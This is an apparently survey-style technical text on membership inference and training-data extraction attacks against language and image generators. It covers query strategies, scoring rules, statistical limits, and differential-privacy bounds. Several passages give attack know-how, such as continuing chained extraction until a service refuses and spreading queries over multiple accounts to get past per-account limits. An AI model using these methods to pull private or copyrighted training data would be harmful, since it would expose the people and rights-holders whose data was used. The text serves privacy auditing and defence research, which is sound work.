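# Membership inference and data extraction attacks on generative models using multiple queries

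## What the attacks try to find out and how queries are combined

A generative model is a program trained on a large collection of examples to produce text, images or sound. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output resembles those examples. Some examples leave a trace that an outsider can detect, and two kinds of attack look for these traces. In membership inference, the attacker has an item, such as a news article or a medical scan, and tries to decide from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data. Items that were in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. In extraction, the attacker tries to make the model output exact or near-exact copies of training data.

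Both attacks use queries, each consisting of one request to the model and the model's answer. A single query is rarely conclusive, so attackers send many. They must choose what to send and how to combine the answers into one conclusion.

The term "attacker" covers thieves, auditors testing their own systems, and copyright claimants, who all have different aims. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone looking for credit card numbers can check each candidate elsewhere, so wrong outputs matter little as long as a right one eventually turns up. *Mace* (Xu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) describes an auditor's case, in which a clinical research institution wants to publish synthetic medical images in place of real ones. The institution needs to know whether the images, or the model behind them, would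 reveal whose scans were used in training, and whether the number of images it releases makes a difference. Copyright claimants want evidence for a court. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that in two US rulings the judges found no compelling evidence from the plaintiffs that the models could output copies of their works.

### Membership inference and extraction

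*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an item from the training set or a new one from the same source. The attacker, who may query the model, has to guess which it is. Most attacks first compute a membership score, which should be higher for members, and guess "member" when it passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the item. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss suggests membership.

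The standard test for extraction from language models uses 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of known training text. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (the suffix).

A successful extraction proves membership only if the model memorized the text, and models also reproduce text for other reasons. For example, a capable model can repeat a sentence from its prompt whether or not that sentence was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) therefore requires a matched comparison, in which the same test is run on similar items known not to be in the training data. The paper applies this to OLMo 2 32B, a language model with a public training corpus, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With ten-token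 suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the member passages exactly. The false-positive rate, measured on the non-members, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate could be due to predictable text. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

The target's length matters because a longer passage has more plausible alternatives. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) estimates the chance that a model outputs the target without having trained on it as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. This assumes that all those outputs are about equally likely beforehand, and nobody can count them exactly. Still, the ratio explains why a long, unusual passage obtained from a few short prompts is strong evidence of training, and why trying many prompts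 weakens that evidence.

Failing to extract a text from a model does not prove that the model wasn't trained on it. Models do not memorize all of their training data, and as Cooper and colleagues stress, a given procedure will not extract everything they did memorize.

### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a number y(v), called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary, and converts these numbers into probabilities:

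P(v) = exp(y(v)/T) / Σ exp(y(u)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

T is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. Lowering the temperature therefore shifts probability towards the most likely token, and raising it spreads probability more evenly across the tokens.

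Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same answer. Random decoding samples each token according to its probability, sometimes only from the k most likely tokens (top-k sampling). A different token early on can change the rest of the text, so sending the same prompt ten times may return ten different continuations.

The generation probability p_z is the chance that one query produces the target sequence z. It equals the product of the probabilities of z's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Hayes and colleagues show that greedy decoding can miss a target with a high p_z. In their example, the language model Pythia 12B predicted the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix correctly, but ranked the next correct token second. Greedy decoding chose the first-ranked token instead, and the output never returned to the target text. Sampling from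 the top 40 tokens produced the entire suffix with a probability of 16.2% per query. Under the yes-or-no test, this text would have counted as not extractable, though a handful of attempts would probably have produced it. Hayes and colleagues therefore call a target (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the probability that n independent queries produce it at least once is p or more. For a given n and p, this depends only on p_z.

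### What the attacker can see

With text-only access, the attacker sees only the generated text. With probability access, the attacker also sees the probability the model gives each token. An attacker who holds the weights can compute those probabilities directly and choose any decoding method. The names for these levels vary. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) reserves "black-box" for text-only access and calls probability access "gray-box", whereas older work on classifiers uses "black-box" for attacks with access to the model's confidence.

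The number of queries an attack needs depends largely on the attacker's access to the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) obtains p_z from a single pass of the text through the model, without sampling. The membership attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) needs two passes, one through the target model and one through a reference model. With text-only access, the attacker has to estimate probabilities by counting answers. On open models, Yi and Li sample 100 next words at each position from the second word on, or 3,100 samples for a 32-word text. They then repeat this with unrelated non-member text placed in front, because the added text disturbs the model's predictions more on members.

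Having access to a model's weights as well as its output probabilities seems to help much less with membership inference. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), which deals with classifiers, reports that attacks using only outputs do nearly as well as attacks with full access, because the loss is the best single predictor of membership.

### How to tell whether an attack works

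Accuracy, the share of correct guesses on a test set that is half members and half non-members, is a misleading measure of a membership inference attack. Carlini and colleagues show this with two imaginary attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time on everybody. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first puts anyone's privacy at risk.

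Accuracy also depends on where the attacker sets the threshold. A more lenient threshold catches more members but wrongly flags more non-members. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of members caught) against the false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged) at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as one number, the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate members from non-members perfectly.

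AUC is useful for comparing attacks, but it averages over all false-positive rates, including ones too high to support an accusation. The alternative is to report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. The choice of metric can make a drastic difference. On an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained, the simple loss attack reached 60% accuracy but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

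False positives are a bigger problem in real searches because members are usually far fewer than half of the candidates, as Xu and colleagues observe. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidate documents are members. An attack that detects 40% of members at a 5% false-positive rate flags 40 members and 495 non-members, so more than nine in ten flagged documents are non-members. An attack that detects only 10% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 10 members and about 10 non-members. A data thief who can check each hit might prefer the first attack. A claimant in court needs stronger evidence than either attack provides, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the claimant must also show that the false-positive rate is low, which is hard for a model whose training data are secret.

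### Four ways to spend queries

The query budget, n, is the number of queries an attacker sends for one target. The simplest way to use it is repeated sampling: sending the same prompt n times to a model that samples its outputs randomly. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give the model the first half of a text, collect 50 or 100 continuations and measure how much each overlaps with the real second half. A temperature near 1 worked best for them, because lower temperatures give less variety and higher ones distort the probabilities the attack relies on. Repeated sampling works just as well for extraction, where the attacker keeps sampling until the target appears.

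An attacker can also vary the prompt while keeping the target. Once a model has written a word that differs from the target, the rest of its continuation follows from its own text and reveals little about the original. Yi and Li therefore ask only for the next word, after every prefix of the target in turn. An attacker can also alter the item itself. Some language models fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, and an earlier attack on such models tested each text under 32 different patterns of hidden words. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) chooses the patterns carefully, uses only three passes, and still raises the average AUC on one model, LLaDA, from 0.819 to 0.902.

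Chained prompts suit long extraction because the probability of an exact continuation shrinks with every further token, which makes asking for a whole book at once hopeless. Ahmed and colleagues supply only a short piece of a book's opening, then repeatedly ask the service to continue from the text already returned. They stop when the service refuses or signals the end of the book, or when the budget runs out. Each query depends on the one before, so the queries are not separate attempts at the same thing, and an early refusal ends the run.

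The remaining option, called dataset inference, is to spread the queries over many items from one collection, such as a newspaper's archive. A score too weak to show whether any single article was in the training data may be strong enough, when pooled over thousands of articles, to show that the archive was. The pooled result does not show whether any particular article was included.

### From many answers to one score

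An invented example shows how much the rule for combining answers matters. The target sentence is "Marta lined up her mother's green bottles on the sill before the ferry turned north." The attacker sends the first five words ten times and scores each continuation by the share of the remaining ten words that it contains. The scores are 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The sixth continuation has only one wrong word, "south" instead of "north."

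The attacker has set each rule's threshold by running the same ten-query test on known non-members and choosing the value that only one in twenty of them exceeds.

| Rule | Score | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.30 | Non-member |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.25 | Non-member |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | Member |

The mean reflects the typical continuation, so one near-copy among nine ordinary continuations has little effect on it. The maximum uses only the near-copy. Hallinan and colleagues favour the maximum, arguing that a model will rarely reproduce a non-member closely, so even one close match is informative. The maximum also did best on their small validation sets. Xu and colleagues describe the same choice for images, where one score averages over all generated images within a set distance of the target and another uses only the nearest image.

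Now suppose the target is a stock phrase from a business email, and all ten continuations score between 0.4 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.44. The verdicts swap, so using the mean now classifies the phrase as a member, while using the maximum classifies it as a non-member. Any competent model could have written the phrase without having seen that email. Differences between items, such as how predictable they are, are record-level noise, and repeating the query does not remove them. Averaging reduces only query noise, which is the variation that comes from random answers, so the gains from averaging level off. The maximum can only rise as answers accumulate, even for non-members, so a threshold set with ten queries is no longer valid with a hundred.

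Log-likelihoods combine evidence across the positions of a text. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Attackers usually divide the sum by the number of tokens so that long and short texts are comparable. An attacker with access to probabilities needs only one pass through the model. For attackers who see only text, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, estimate each word's probability from the first words of repeated answers. A word that never appears would get a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so they add a small constant and give partial credit for words of similar meaning. Such zeros are common when there are few samples. On paid services, Niu and colleagues limited themselves to ten samples per word, and a word with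 a true probability of 5% fails to appear in ten samples about 60% of the time.

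## Theory of combining membership scores

In theory, as in experiments on real models, AUC rises over the first queries and then levels off, because additional queries cannot average out record-level noise. If each query gave independent evidence, an attacker with enough queries could determine any record's membership, however weak the signal left by training.

### Independent evidence

An answer is evidence of membership to the extent that it is likelier for a member than for a non-member. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, Λ. Carlini and colleagues build their attack on a standard result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma: at any fixed false-positive rate, no test catches more members than one that sets a threshold on this ratio. When n answers are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add:

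log Λ = log Λ₁ + log Λ₂ + … + log Λₙ

Suppose each query returns a score with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, centred on 0 for non-members and on δ for members. The number δ is the membership shift, the average amount by which training raises an item's score. Each log-likelihood ratio then averages δ²/2σ² for members and −δ²/2σ² for non-members, with a standard deviation of δ/σ. After n queries the gap between the two averages is n times as wide, while the standard deviation has grown only by a factor of √n, because random errors partly cancel. The separation (the gap measured in standard deviations) is therefore √n·δ/σ, and

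AUC = Φ(√n·δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With δ = 1 and σ = 3, one query gives an AUC of 0.59, ten give 0.77 and a hundred give 0.99. A weaker trace only raises the price: halving δ quadruples the number of queries needed for the same AUC.

### The genomic precedent

Geneticists worked through this arithmetic when they asked whether summary statistics could reveal who had taken part in a study. Many studies of disease genes published only the frequency of each genetic variant among their participants, partly to protect participants' identities. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that someone who has a person's genetic profile can detect that person in such pooled data.

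The method uses SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each SNP, it compares how far the person's genotype is from the frequency in the mixture and from the frequency in a reference population. One participant among hundreds barely changes any frequency, so a single SNP gives almost no evidence of membership. The method therefore averages the difference between the two distances over all SNPs and divides by the standard error, which makes the test statistic grow with the square root of the number of SNPs. In simulations, 10,000 to 50,000 SNPs were enough to detect a person who contributed between 10% and 0.1% of the DNA. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, the method identified every contributor without a false positive. In two-person mixtures, it also flagged the contributors' relatives.

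The simulations varied measurement noise and the number of SNPs separately. Noise mattered much less, because the simulated instrument averaged about 16 probes per SNP. Adding probes is like repeating a query, and adding SNPs is like making a new one.

*The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* (Visscher and Hill, 2009) derives how the method's accuracy depends on the number of SNPs and the size of the study. With m independent SNPs and N people in the study, the log-likelihood ratio averages about m/(2N) for a participant and −m/(2N) for anyone else, with a variance of about m/N in both cases. The two means are therefore √(m/N) standard deviations apart. An attacker needs about six SNPs per participant to identify 80% of participants at a 5% false-positive rate, and about 50 per participant to identify 99% at a false-positive rate of one in a million. For a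 study of 1,000 people, the stricter target requires about 50,000 SNPs.

*Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool* (Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues, 2009) analysed the same problem to advise researchers on how many SNPs they could safely publish. Its relation also gives a separation of √(m/N). *Quantifying the Privacy Risks of Learning High-Dimensional Graphical Models* (Murakonda, Shokri and Theodorakopoulos, 2019) extended this relation from lists of frequencies to models that capture dependence between attributes, replacing m with the model's number of independent parameters. Quadrupling the parameters doubles the separation, although the gain in detection shrinks as the separation grows. On location, purchase and genome data, the likelihood-ratio attack came very close to the predicted limit.

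The square-root rule fails when markers overlap. People tend to inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so two neighbours carry partly the same evidence. Visscher and Hill's variance formula for pairs of SNPs implies a separation of

√( (m/N) / (1 + (m − 1)r²) ),

where r² is the average squared correlation between pairs. As m grows, this approaches 1/√(N·r²) and further SNPs stop helping. Visscher and Hill estimate that the human genome holds only about 50,000 effectively independent SNPs, however many a laboratory measures.

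Wrong assumptions also make the false-positive rate unreliable. *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) tested Homer and colleagues' method on public genotypes and found that non-participants' scores depended so heavily on the underlying assumptions that accurate thresholds were hard to set. By then, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust had already restricted access to pooled data in response to Homer and colleagues' finding.

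### A model with two kinds of noise

Repeated queries to a generative model provide overlapping information, much as neighbouring SNPs do. The answers are independent draws once the item and prompt are fixed, but all answers about an item share the same record-level noise.

A simple model captures this by splitting the score from one query into three parts:

score = membership shift + record-level noise + query noise

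The membership shift is δ for members and 0 for non-members. Record-level noise takes one value per item, with variance τ², and query noise takes a new value with every answer, with variance σ². The average of n scores therefore has variance τ² + σ²/n. The difference between a random member's average and a random non-member's is normal, with mean δ and twice that variance. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

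AUC(n) = Φ( δ / √(2(τ² + σ²/n)) )

As n grows, AUC approaches a ceiling of Φ(δ/(τ√2)). On a test set that is half members, the most accurate threshold is halfway between the two group averages, and its accuracy is Φ(δ / (2√(τ² + σ²/n))).

The following values use δ = 1, τ = 1 and σ = 3. They illustrate the model and do not describe any real system.

| Queries per item | AUC | Accuracy at the best threshold | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | AUC without record-level noise |
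|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 2.2% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 5.5% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 8.6% | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 0.76 | 0.69 | 9.2% | 1.00 |

Record-level noise makes almost no difference with one query, because query noise is much larger, but it accounts for nearly all the remaining error with a hundred. The ninety extra queries between the second and third rows raise the AUC by 0.05, and further queries can raise it by at most about 0.01 in total.

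An attacker can use the ratio σ²/τ², which is 9 here, to decide roughly when to stop querying. After 9 queries the two kinds of noise are equal, and after 90 the separation has reached 95% of its limit. An auditor with a set of known non-members can estimate σ² from the spread of scores within each item and τ² from the spread between the items' long-run averages.

In this model, every member's score shifts by the same amount, but in practice training leaves a strong trace of some items and hardly any of others. A few strongly memorized items can raise the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates well above the values in the table, even when the AUC is the same.

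An attacker who overlooks record-level noise will also be overconfident. If they treat a hundred answers about one record as independent evidence, they would expect the averages of non-members to have a standard deviation of √(10/100), or 0.32, when it is actually 1.04. A threshold meant to flag 5% of non-members would then flag 31% of them.

In that example the mistake affects only the threshold, but it can also spoil the ranking of items if some evidence repeats more than the rest. *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (Oakley, Stites and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees the average of each attribute in a private dataset and multiplies likelihood ratios as though the attributes were independent. In one constructed population, half of the attributes are copies of a single one, and they outweigh the useful evidence in the other half. An attacker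 who knows which attributes are copies can drop them and avoid this problem. In a variant where the attacker must first work out which half contains the copies, dropping the wrong half gives results worse than random guessing.

### What sets the ceiling

Repeating a prompt can reveal at most the model's output distribution for that prompt. Anyone who already knew this distribution could generate a hundred answers from it without contacting the model. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) states the general principle that processing data cannot make two hypotheses easier to tell apart. A text-only attacker who repeats a prompt therefore cannot outdo an attacker who knows the whole distribution. As the sample grows, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities, and the text-only attacker's results approach those of an attacker who computes the same score directly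 from the true probabilities.

Estimating a word's probability by counting how often it appears can take many queries. For a word with probability p, the estimate from n answers has a relative error of about √((1 − p)/(np)). Reducing this error to 10% takes 100 answers if the probability is 50%, and 1,900 if it is 5%. A likelihood score depends heavily on such improbable words because their log probabilities are large in magnitude. If the service samples only from the k most likely tokens, a word outside that group never appears, so the attacker cannot estimate its probability from any number of answers.

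Probability access thus removes query noise but not record-level noise. To raise the ceiling, the attacker needs a score that better separates members from non-members. Xu and colleagues argue similarly that, for generative models, once the attacker chooses what to measure about an item, the best possible rule estimates the probability of membership from that measurement and applies a threshold. Only a more informative measurement can then improve the attack. For image generators trained alongside a discriminator (a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones), they propose combining the discriminator's rating of the target with the target's distance from the nearest generated image.

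Another way to raise the ceiling is to compare each item's loss on the target model with the same item's loss on other models. Carlini and colleagues train "shadow models", some with the item in their training data and some without it. They fit a normal distribution to the item's loss in each group and check which distribution better explains its loss on the target model. An item that is easy to predict has a low loss in both groups, so a low loss alone is no longer mistaken for membership. In the two-noise model, this reduces τ. Halving τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the ceiling from 0.76 to 0.92, but the AUC with a single query stays at 0.59. Calibration therefore mainly helps attackers who can also make many queries. Training shadow models is impractical for an outsider attacking a large commercial model, so such an attacker has to use comparisons that require less computation.

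Varying the queries can also raise the maximum AUC, because some of the apparent record-level noise is specific to the prompt. For example, one opening may make a text easier to continue than another. Suppose that, of the variance τ² = 1, a share of 0.4 is common to all prompts about an item and 0.6 is specific to each prompt. A hundred repeats of one prompt give an AUC of 0.75, as before. A hundred different prompts, sent once each, give 0.84, and unlimited different prompts give 0.87, the limit set by the common share of 0.4.

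Under these assumptions, a new prompt helps more than a repeat as long as it reveals membership as well as the original does. If altering the prompt reduces the average shift from 1 to 0.7, the hundred different prompts give an AUC of 0.76, hardly better than repeating the original. An attacker who runs out of good prompts should go back to repeating them. Pooling scores over many items from one collection also avoids the problem, since each item has its own record-level noise, but the result applies to the collection rather than to individual items.

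How a model was trained limits the accuracy of membership inference, and no method of querying can change that limit, even for an attacker who holds the model's weights. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) proves that the accuracy of the best possible attack depends on a single quantity, which measures how differently a trained model relates to an item from its training set and to a fresh item from the same source. If training uses the data only through averages, this quantity shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of training items. If the model overfits, meaning that it matches its training items far better than new ones, attacks based on the loss can become almost perfect.

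### When the maximum beats the mean

In the two-noise model, membership raises every answer's score by the same small amount, and the mean is the right summary. The maximum discards most of the data. With δ = 1, τ = 1 and σ = 3, the maximum of 100 scores gives an AUC of about 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the mean.

Queries about memorized text often return ordinary continuations with an occasional near-copy among them. Suppose that each query has a 2% probability of producing a near-copy if the item is a member and a 0.01% probability if it is not. Near-copies score 0.9, while ordinary continuations score 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within an item and 0.05 between items. The near-copies raise a member's expected score by only 0.014, much less than the differences between items, so the mean score over a hundred queries has an AUC of about 0.58. Flagging items whose highest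 score over the same queries exceeds 0.8 identifies 87% of members and wrongly flags about 1% of non-members.

The likelihood ratio explains the result. A near-copy is 200 times as likely from a member as from a non-member, so each one multiplies the odds of membership by 200, while each ordinary continuation multiplies them by 0.98. A hundred ordinary continuations reduce the odds to about 13% of their starting value, and a single near-copy more than offsets this. Taking the maximum score is a good shortcut as long as near-copies are rare enough that one is decisive.

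Keeping only the highest score works less well when the number of queries is very large. After 10,000 queries, 63% of non-members would also have produced at least one near-copy by chance. Counting near-copies still works, because a member would have produced about 200 and a non-member about one. The attacker can therefore do better by scoring each answer as a near-copy or not and averaging the results, but still has to calibrate the count on known non-members.

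### Limits from differential privacy

The ceilings so far depend on the data and the attacker's method, but differential privacy provides one that holds for every attack. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any possible outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's influence on each weight update and adding random noise to the update.

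The limit on membership inference follows from Bayes' rule. If the attacker starts with even odds that a record is a member, the trained model can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε. The chance of guessing correctly is then at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

a bound that *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) writes in the equivalent form 1/(1 + e^−ε). It is 0.52 at ε = 0.1, 0.73 at ε = 1, 0.88 at ε = 2 and 0.98 at ε = 4. The same inequalities limit the AUC to the same values, and they keep the true-positive rate below e^ε times the false-positive rate. At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can catch at most 0.27% of members.

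*White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze et al., 2019) gives a simpler but looser bound, in which training raises the probability of membership by at most ε/4. When members are rare, the attacker's starting probability matters more than the model's answers, and *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) includes it in the bound. If only 1% of candidates are members, the best attack on a model trained with ε = 1 can raise the probability for any one candidate to at most 2.7%.

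None of these bounds depends on n, because the attacker queries a model that already has the protection built in, and the answers are computed from its weights. *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (2026) restates the rule that no procedure independent of the data can make a protected output less private. This independence fails if a service also checks its answers against the original training texts, for example to block exact copies. Those answers use the data a second time, so the guarantee no longer covers them.

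The differential privacy guarantee applies to one record at a time. If a text appears k times in the training data and the attacker tests whether any copy was included, the limit on accuracy depends on kε instead of ε. At ε = 1, five copies raise the maximum accuracy from 0.73 to 0.99.

Many developers use a weaker guarantee that allows a small probability of failure, written here as η instead of the usual δ to avoid confusion with the membership shift. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) presents a bound for this case that corresponds to a maximum accuracy of (e^ε + η)/(1 + e^ε), and notes that some attacks reach it.

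For the usual way of training with noise, however, the bound is very loose. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) analyses the noise directly instead of starting from ε. In one setting with ε = 4, the general formula limits attack accuracy to about 0.985, while the direct analysis limits it to 0.68. The bounds differ because ε has to cover the most revealing outcomes, however rare, whereas accuracy depends mostly on typical ones. A large ε therefore doesn't prove that an attack will succeed.

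This kind of protection can severely degrade a generative model. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers trained an image generator with ε = 100, which is far too large for the general formula to guarantee anything. A classifier they then trained on 50,000 of the generated images was less than 20% accurate on real images from ten categories.

In the two-noise model, adding fresh noise to each answer protects less than adding noise during training. Fresh noise adds to σ, and the attacker can average it away over many queries. Training noise is fixed once the weights are fixed, so it affects every query about an item in the same way and adds to τ.

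Dong and colleagues calculate how quickly such protection weakens as answers accumulate. If one noisy answer has privacy level μ, telling whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as telling from a single draw whether a normal distribution is centred on 0 or on μ. They consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. For n answers with the same μ, the combined value is μ√n, even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. If each answer has μ = 0.5, the combined value reaches 1 after four answers. After 36 it is 3, and an attacker could keep the rates of false positives and missed members both to about 7%. After 144 it is 6, and both error rates could be as low as 0.1%.

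Those error rates describe the worst case, in which the attacker knows exactly what the answers would look like with and without the record and so faces no record-level noise. A real attacker would make more errors, but a provider can't rely on that. To keep the total at 0.5 over 144 answers, the provider would have to add twelve times as much noise to each answer.

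## Theory of extracting a text in a given number of attempts

Averaging membership scores over more queries estimates a single number more precisely, but record-level noise limits what an attacker can learn from it. Extraction, by contrast, succeeds as soon as one answer contains the target text. Each further attempt therefore raises the chance of success, provided the model can produce the text at all. The number of attempts needed depends on the generation probability p_z.

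### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Suppose the attacker sends a prompt x and hopes for the suffix z, made up of the tokens z₁, z₂, …, z_k. The model has to choose each of these tokens in turn, so

p_z = P(z₁ | x) · P(z₂ | x, z₁) · … · P(z_k | x, z₁, …, z_{k−1}).

The token probabilities already include the effects of temperature and any top-k limit. Because they multiply, a long passage can have a low probability even when each token's probability is only slightly below 1. The table shows this for a 50-token suffix whose tokens all have the same probability.

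| Probability of each token | p_z | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 1 | 4 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 9 | 38 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 135 | 580 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 49,000 | 210,000 |

In the example from Hayes and colleagues, the passage that greedy decoding missed has a p_z of 16.2%, or about 96% per token. Given the correct preceding text, the model ranks one token of the passage second and all the others first. Greedy decoding would therefore have completed the passage if it had chosen the second-ranked token at that one position.

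Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, but this can miss the most likely text. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 55% and token B 40%. After B, it continues with a memorized passage 90% of the time. After A, it has many plausible continuations, the most likely of which has a probability of 10%. The memorized text then has an overall probability of 36%, but greedy decoding always returns the text that starts with A, which has a probability of only 5.5%. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) points out that p_z can only be 0 or 1 under greedy decoding, so a greedy test cannot distinguish a text the model almost produces from one it is very unlikely to produce.

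Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can compute p_z by running the known text through the model once, without sampling. The same pass gives p_z for any division of the text into prompt and suffix. Hayes and colleagues checked the method by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The observed success rates matched the calculated probabilities.

The shortcut works because ordinary language models write from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start from hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, often in a random order, and p_z depends on that order. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the probability over several trial orders. The total probability of near-copies is also hard to compute, because it is a sum over every acceptable variant. With a vocabulary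 of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has about 1.6 million variants that differ in one token, and more than a trillion that differ in two. Hayes and colleagues suggest sampling answers and counting those that are close enough.

### The number of attempts needed

One attempt misses the target with probability 1 − p_z. If the attempts are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p_z)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

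1 − (1 − p_z)^n.

To reach a chance of at least p, the attacker needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

A target that satisfies this inequality is (n, p)-discoverably extractable. The traditional greedy test is the special case where n = p = 1.

For the passage with p_z = 16.2%, the first success takes about six attempts on average (1/0.162). Six attempts give only a 65% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance requires log(0.05)/log(0.838) = 16.95, or 17 attempts.

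When p_z is small, an attacker needs about 3/p_z attempts for a 95% chance of extracting the text at least once. By the same rule, if 100 attempts have all failed, the attacker can be 95% confident that p_z is below about 3%, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

Hayes and colleagues recommend no particular n or p, because the acceptable risk depends on the content. A provider might tolerate a stock phrase that appears once in ten attempts but not a phone number that appears once in a thousand. They suggest setting n to the number of queries an attacker could afford, and note that a provider can enforce a maximum n by limiting queries. For a target with p_z = 0.1%, a limit of 100 queries per account gives an attacker a 10% chance of extraction with one account and a 63% chance with ten accounts (1,000 queries).

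The formula gives a finite number of attempts even for texts that nobody will ever extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues calculate that extracting a text with a p_z of 10⁻²¹, a value that matters in their tests on books, would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand queries a second, those attempts would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for texts whose p_z exceeds what comparable non-members reach and that some procedure can produce with near certainty within a realistic budget.

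An attacker can also use beam search instead of random sampling. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial continuations at each step, so a second-ranked token does not end the attempt. Cooper and colleagues describe a version that returns 800 continuations for roughly the computation of 20 samples, including some memorized passages that 100,000 random samples would probably miss. Random sampling wastes attempts on repeats of the same likely answers, which beam search avoids. Beam search requires control over decoding, which a typical chat service does not offer.

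### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that the prompt, model and settings stay the same and that each output is sampled independently. If a service stores its first answer and returns it again, a hundred identical requests are no more likely to extract the text than one. Requests within a single conversation are not independent either, because each answer becomes part of the next prompt.

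The formula can overestimate the chance of success when p_z varies between sessions. Suppose a service assigns half of all sessions to a filter that always blocks the target, while in the other half p_z is 20%. The average is 10%, for which the formula predicts a 96% chance of success in 30 attempts. If all 30 take place in one session, the chance is only 50%, because half of the sessions can never succeed. If each attempt takes place in a new session, the chance is 96%, as predicted.

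*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this kind of dependence can only reduce the chance of success below the formula's value. It also measures the dependence across five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 maths problems 256 times. The correlation due to differences between sessions was about 0.0007, where 0 means independence, so the formula is a good approximation for a fixed model with fixed settings. The test did not include the filters, stored answers and model updates that a deployed service may add.

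An attacker can also vary the prompt deliberately. If attempt i uses a prompt with success probability p_i, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n). An attacker who knows the best prompt should use it every time. Usually nobody knows in advance which prompt is best, so spreading the attempts over several prompts gives a better chance of success. Suppose that one of ten candidate prompts has a success probability of 10% and the others have none. Sending one randomly chosen prompt 100 times succeeds 10% of the time, while sending each prompt ten times succeeds 65% of the time.

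### From one target to many

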